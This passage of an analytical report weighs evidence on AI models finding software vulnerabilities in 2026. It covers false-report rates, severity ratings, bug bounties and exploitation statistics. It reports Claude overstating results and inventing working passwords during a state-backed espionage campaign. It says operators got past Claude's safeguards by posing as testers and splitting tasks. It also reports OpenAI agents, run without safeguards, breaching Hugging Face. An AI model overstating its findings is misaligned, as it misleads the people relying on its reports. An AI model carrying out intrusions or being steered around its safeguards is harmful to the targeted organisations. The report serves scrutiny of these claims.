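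Mozilla's experience with Firefox shows how fast the tools improved, though it compares models with each other, not with people. Its engineers fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that they found with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. The gain may not be due to the model alone, because Mozilla had also built a harness on top of its existing system for testing with random inputs (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

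The evidence on false reports conflicts. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that, of 97 serious findings from an early version of the new scanner, testers judged 85 valid and new, 11 real but already known, and one invalid. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and considers the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that AI reports were "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

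By contrast, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, rejected 19 of 34 recent reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had nine still to assess. He therefore rejected 76% of the 25 he had assessed. In May, he had spent hours checking five findings that Anthropic had described as confirmed, and only one was a vulnerability, also a minor one.

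Different definitions explain part of this conflict. The firms count a finding as real even if the maintainer already knew about it or doesn't intend to fix it, for example because an attacker could never reach that code, while a maintainer rejects many of the same findings. Judging them requires knowing which inputs a project promises to handle safely, and models also lacked this kind of local knowledge in METR's study of experienced developers. Curl is only one project, and none of these accounts gives the rate of false reports from human experts on the same code.

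The models also overrate how serious flaws are. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic reports the findings that look most serious first, so those Claude overrated are overrepresented in the sample, and the gap across all findings may be smaller.

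Bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders for valid reports of security flaws, come closest to providing a ranking of human hackers. In June 2025, the security company XBOW announced that its AI agent had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a large bounty platform. XBOW's staff checked the agent's reports before submitting them. The leaderboard rewards a steady supply of valid reports, which favours software that can examine many websites at once over a researcher who spends two months on one hard target. First place was therefore good evidence that an agent could find flaws companies would accept, but not that it was a better hacker than the people below it. Stenberg closed curl's own bounty programme in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*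 (2026).

### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be security testers and dividing the work into steps that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, from exploring networks and testing weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and intervened perhaps four to six times in each operation, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking in.

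Claude also overstated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its findings. Most of their tools were standard ones available to any security tester. The campaign is therefore stronger evidence that AI can replace much of the labour in an attack than evidence that it can devise attacks the best hackers could not. Anthropic is the only source for most of this and published few technical details that outsiders could check.

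In the best-known case of 2026, OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. It had been running the agents without the usual safeguards, in a security-testing environment that it had meant to keep isolated. People set up the test, but the agents carried out the breach, which affected one other company. A Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard says the breach took hours and that a person would probably have needed weeks. The comparison with a person is an estimate, since no human team attempted the same breach.

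Criminals have also used AI to find new flaws. Banyan Hill's *AI Just Broke One of Software's Oldest Rules*, an investment newsletter and so a weak source, relays Google's announcement that it had disrupted a criminal group before a planned mass attack. The group had used AI to help find an unknown vulnerability and write an exploit for it, but it isn't clear how much of the work people did.

In another case, Claude found a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let anyone read a website's database without logging in. Attackers later exploited it, and VulnCheck recorded attempts on its decoy servers, which are real vulnerable machines that it puts online to attract attacks. Writing an exploit for a published flaw is much easier than finding the flaw, and it is not known whether these attackers had help from AI.

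### Why a steady 1.4% is hard to interpret

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck considers that share stable. In July, Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro said the numbers did not support the "doom and gloom prophets". At the time, the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no increase over 2025.

The number of exploited flaws has risen by more than half, however, because the total number of flaws has grown. VulnCheck added 1,363 exploited flaws to its catalogue between January and mid-November 2026, while its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 for all of 2025. The share of all recorded flaws that were exploited fell from about 1.8%, based on CVE.ICU's total for 2025, to about 1.4%. Only 495 of the 1,363 were added in the first half of the year, so the pace rose from about 80 a month to almost 200. Additions to the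 US catalogue also rose, from 245 in all of 2025 to 283 in 2026 by autumn, according to NDTV.

The jump in VulnCheck's figures may be partly artificial. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, had only 674 new entries after eight months. Either attacks rose sharply in the autumn, or VulnCheck added a batch of older cases or counts differently. CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026) reports separate figures from the security company Kaspersky that also suggest growth. The number of its Windows users who encountered exploits rose by 21% from the second quarter to the third, and the number of its Linux users who did so rose by 37%. These figures include exploits for old flaws, so they don't show that AI discoveries caused the rise.

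The delay between publication and exploitation also keeps the share low. Suppose researchers publish 4,000 flaws a month, and attackers begin exploiting 2% of them, or 80, six months later. If publication then doubles to 8,000 a month, attackers will still begin exploiting only 80 flaws a month for the next six months. That is 1% of the number published, even though attackers will eventually exploit 2% of the new flaws too. Real delays vary widely. Among flaws that entered VulnCheck's catalogue in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 23% were under attack by the day of publication. Garrity found that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in that half-year, almost the same as before the surge. He thinks companies have overhyped the danger, but accepts that it is too early to tell whether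 exploitation will catch up with discovery.

Some attacks never enter the records. VulnCheck's decoy servers detected attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws from the first half of the year, and only 12 of those 61 were in the US government's catalogue. A skilled spy who steals data without setting off an alarm won't appear in either source. The 1.4% therefore shouldn't be treated as the whole, but hidden attacks aren't evidence that AI attacks are common, because they would leave just as little trace if AI attacks were rare.

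The exploitation rate is also a poor measure of how good the AI's discoveries are. By midsummer, attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI, which is close to the general rate of 1.4%. By November, they had used 2 of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck had traced to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the general rate. But Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can repair them before attackers learn of them, and if this works, few of those flaws should be exploited.

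### Poor security or machine skill

Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two prominent critics of AI companies, argue in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026) that publicised break-ins such as the Hugging Face breach and the similar incidents Anthropic and Meta later disclosed were essentially security failures. They say that talk of models running out of control makes the products seem powerful and shifts the blame from the companies to the software.

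The argument about blame is sound. OpenAI turned off the safeguards and failed to keep its test isolated, and the agent's skill excuses neither. The argument is less convincing about skill, because every successful break-in, including those by the best human hackers, depends on a weakness in the target. Skill is better judged by how hard the weakness was to find and use. An agent shows far more skill by combining several obscure faults than by using an obvious one. Companies rarely publish enough detail to show how hard a break-in was. A useful account would include every command the agent ran and the time a human expert needed for the same target.

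Poor security also can't explain the discoveries in OpenBSD or Linux, whose programmers are among the most careful. The sceptics of Glasswing mostly dispute Anthropic's account of its own model, Mythos, rather than AI's ability to find vulnerabilities. In June, Schneier, a well-known writer on security, objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was withholding details and that Mythos was not better than other models at finding flaws. In November he wrote in *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026) that the pace of discovery had made "a new world". Garrity likewise calls AI an effective tool for finding vulnerabilities.

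Large totals are weaker evidence of skill than the individual flaws. Suppose an expert studies one project for a month and finds three serious flaws, while a model scans 1,000 projects and finds one in each. The model's total is over 300 times larger, even though the expert found three times as many flaws per project. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May, which no team of experts could have read closely in that time. Totals also depend on who pays for the search, and on whether a company assigns identifying numbers to the flaws it finds in its own products or fixes them quietly.

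Comparisons between AI and human security researchers would be fairer if they included cost. If Anthropic published what it spent on computing and human review for each serious flaw that maintainers confirmed, readers could compare that with the cost of hiring a good researcher. This would still undervalue some of the very best researchers, because vulnerability databases count the first flaw of a new kind the same as later ones. These researchers invent new kinds of attack, which then lead others to hundreds of flaws.
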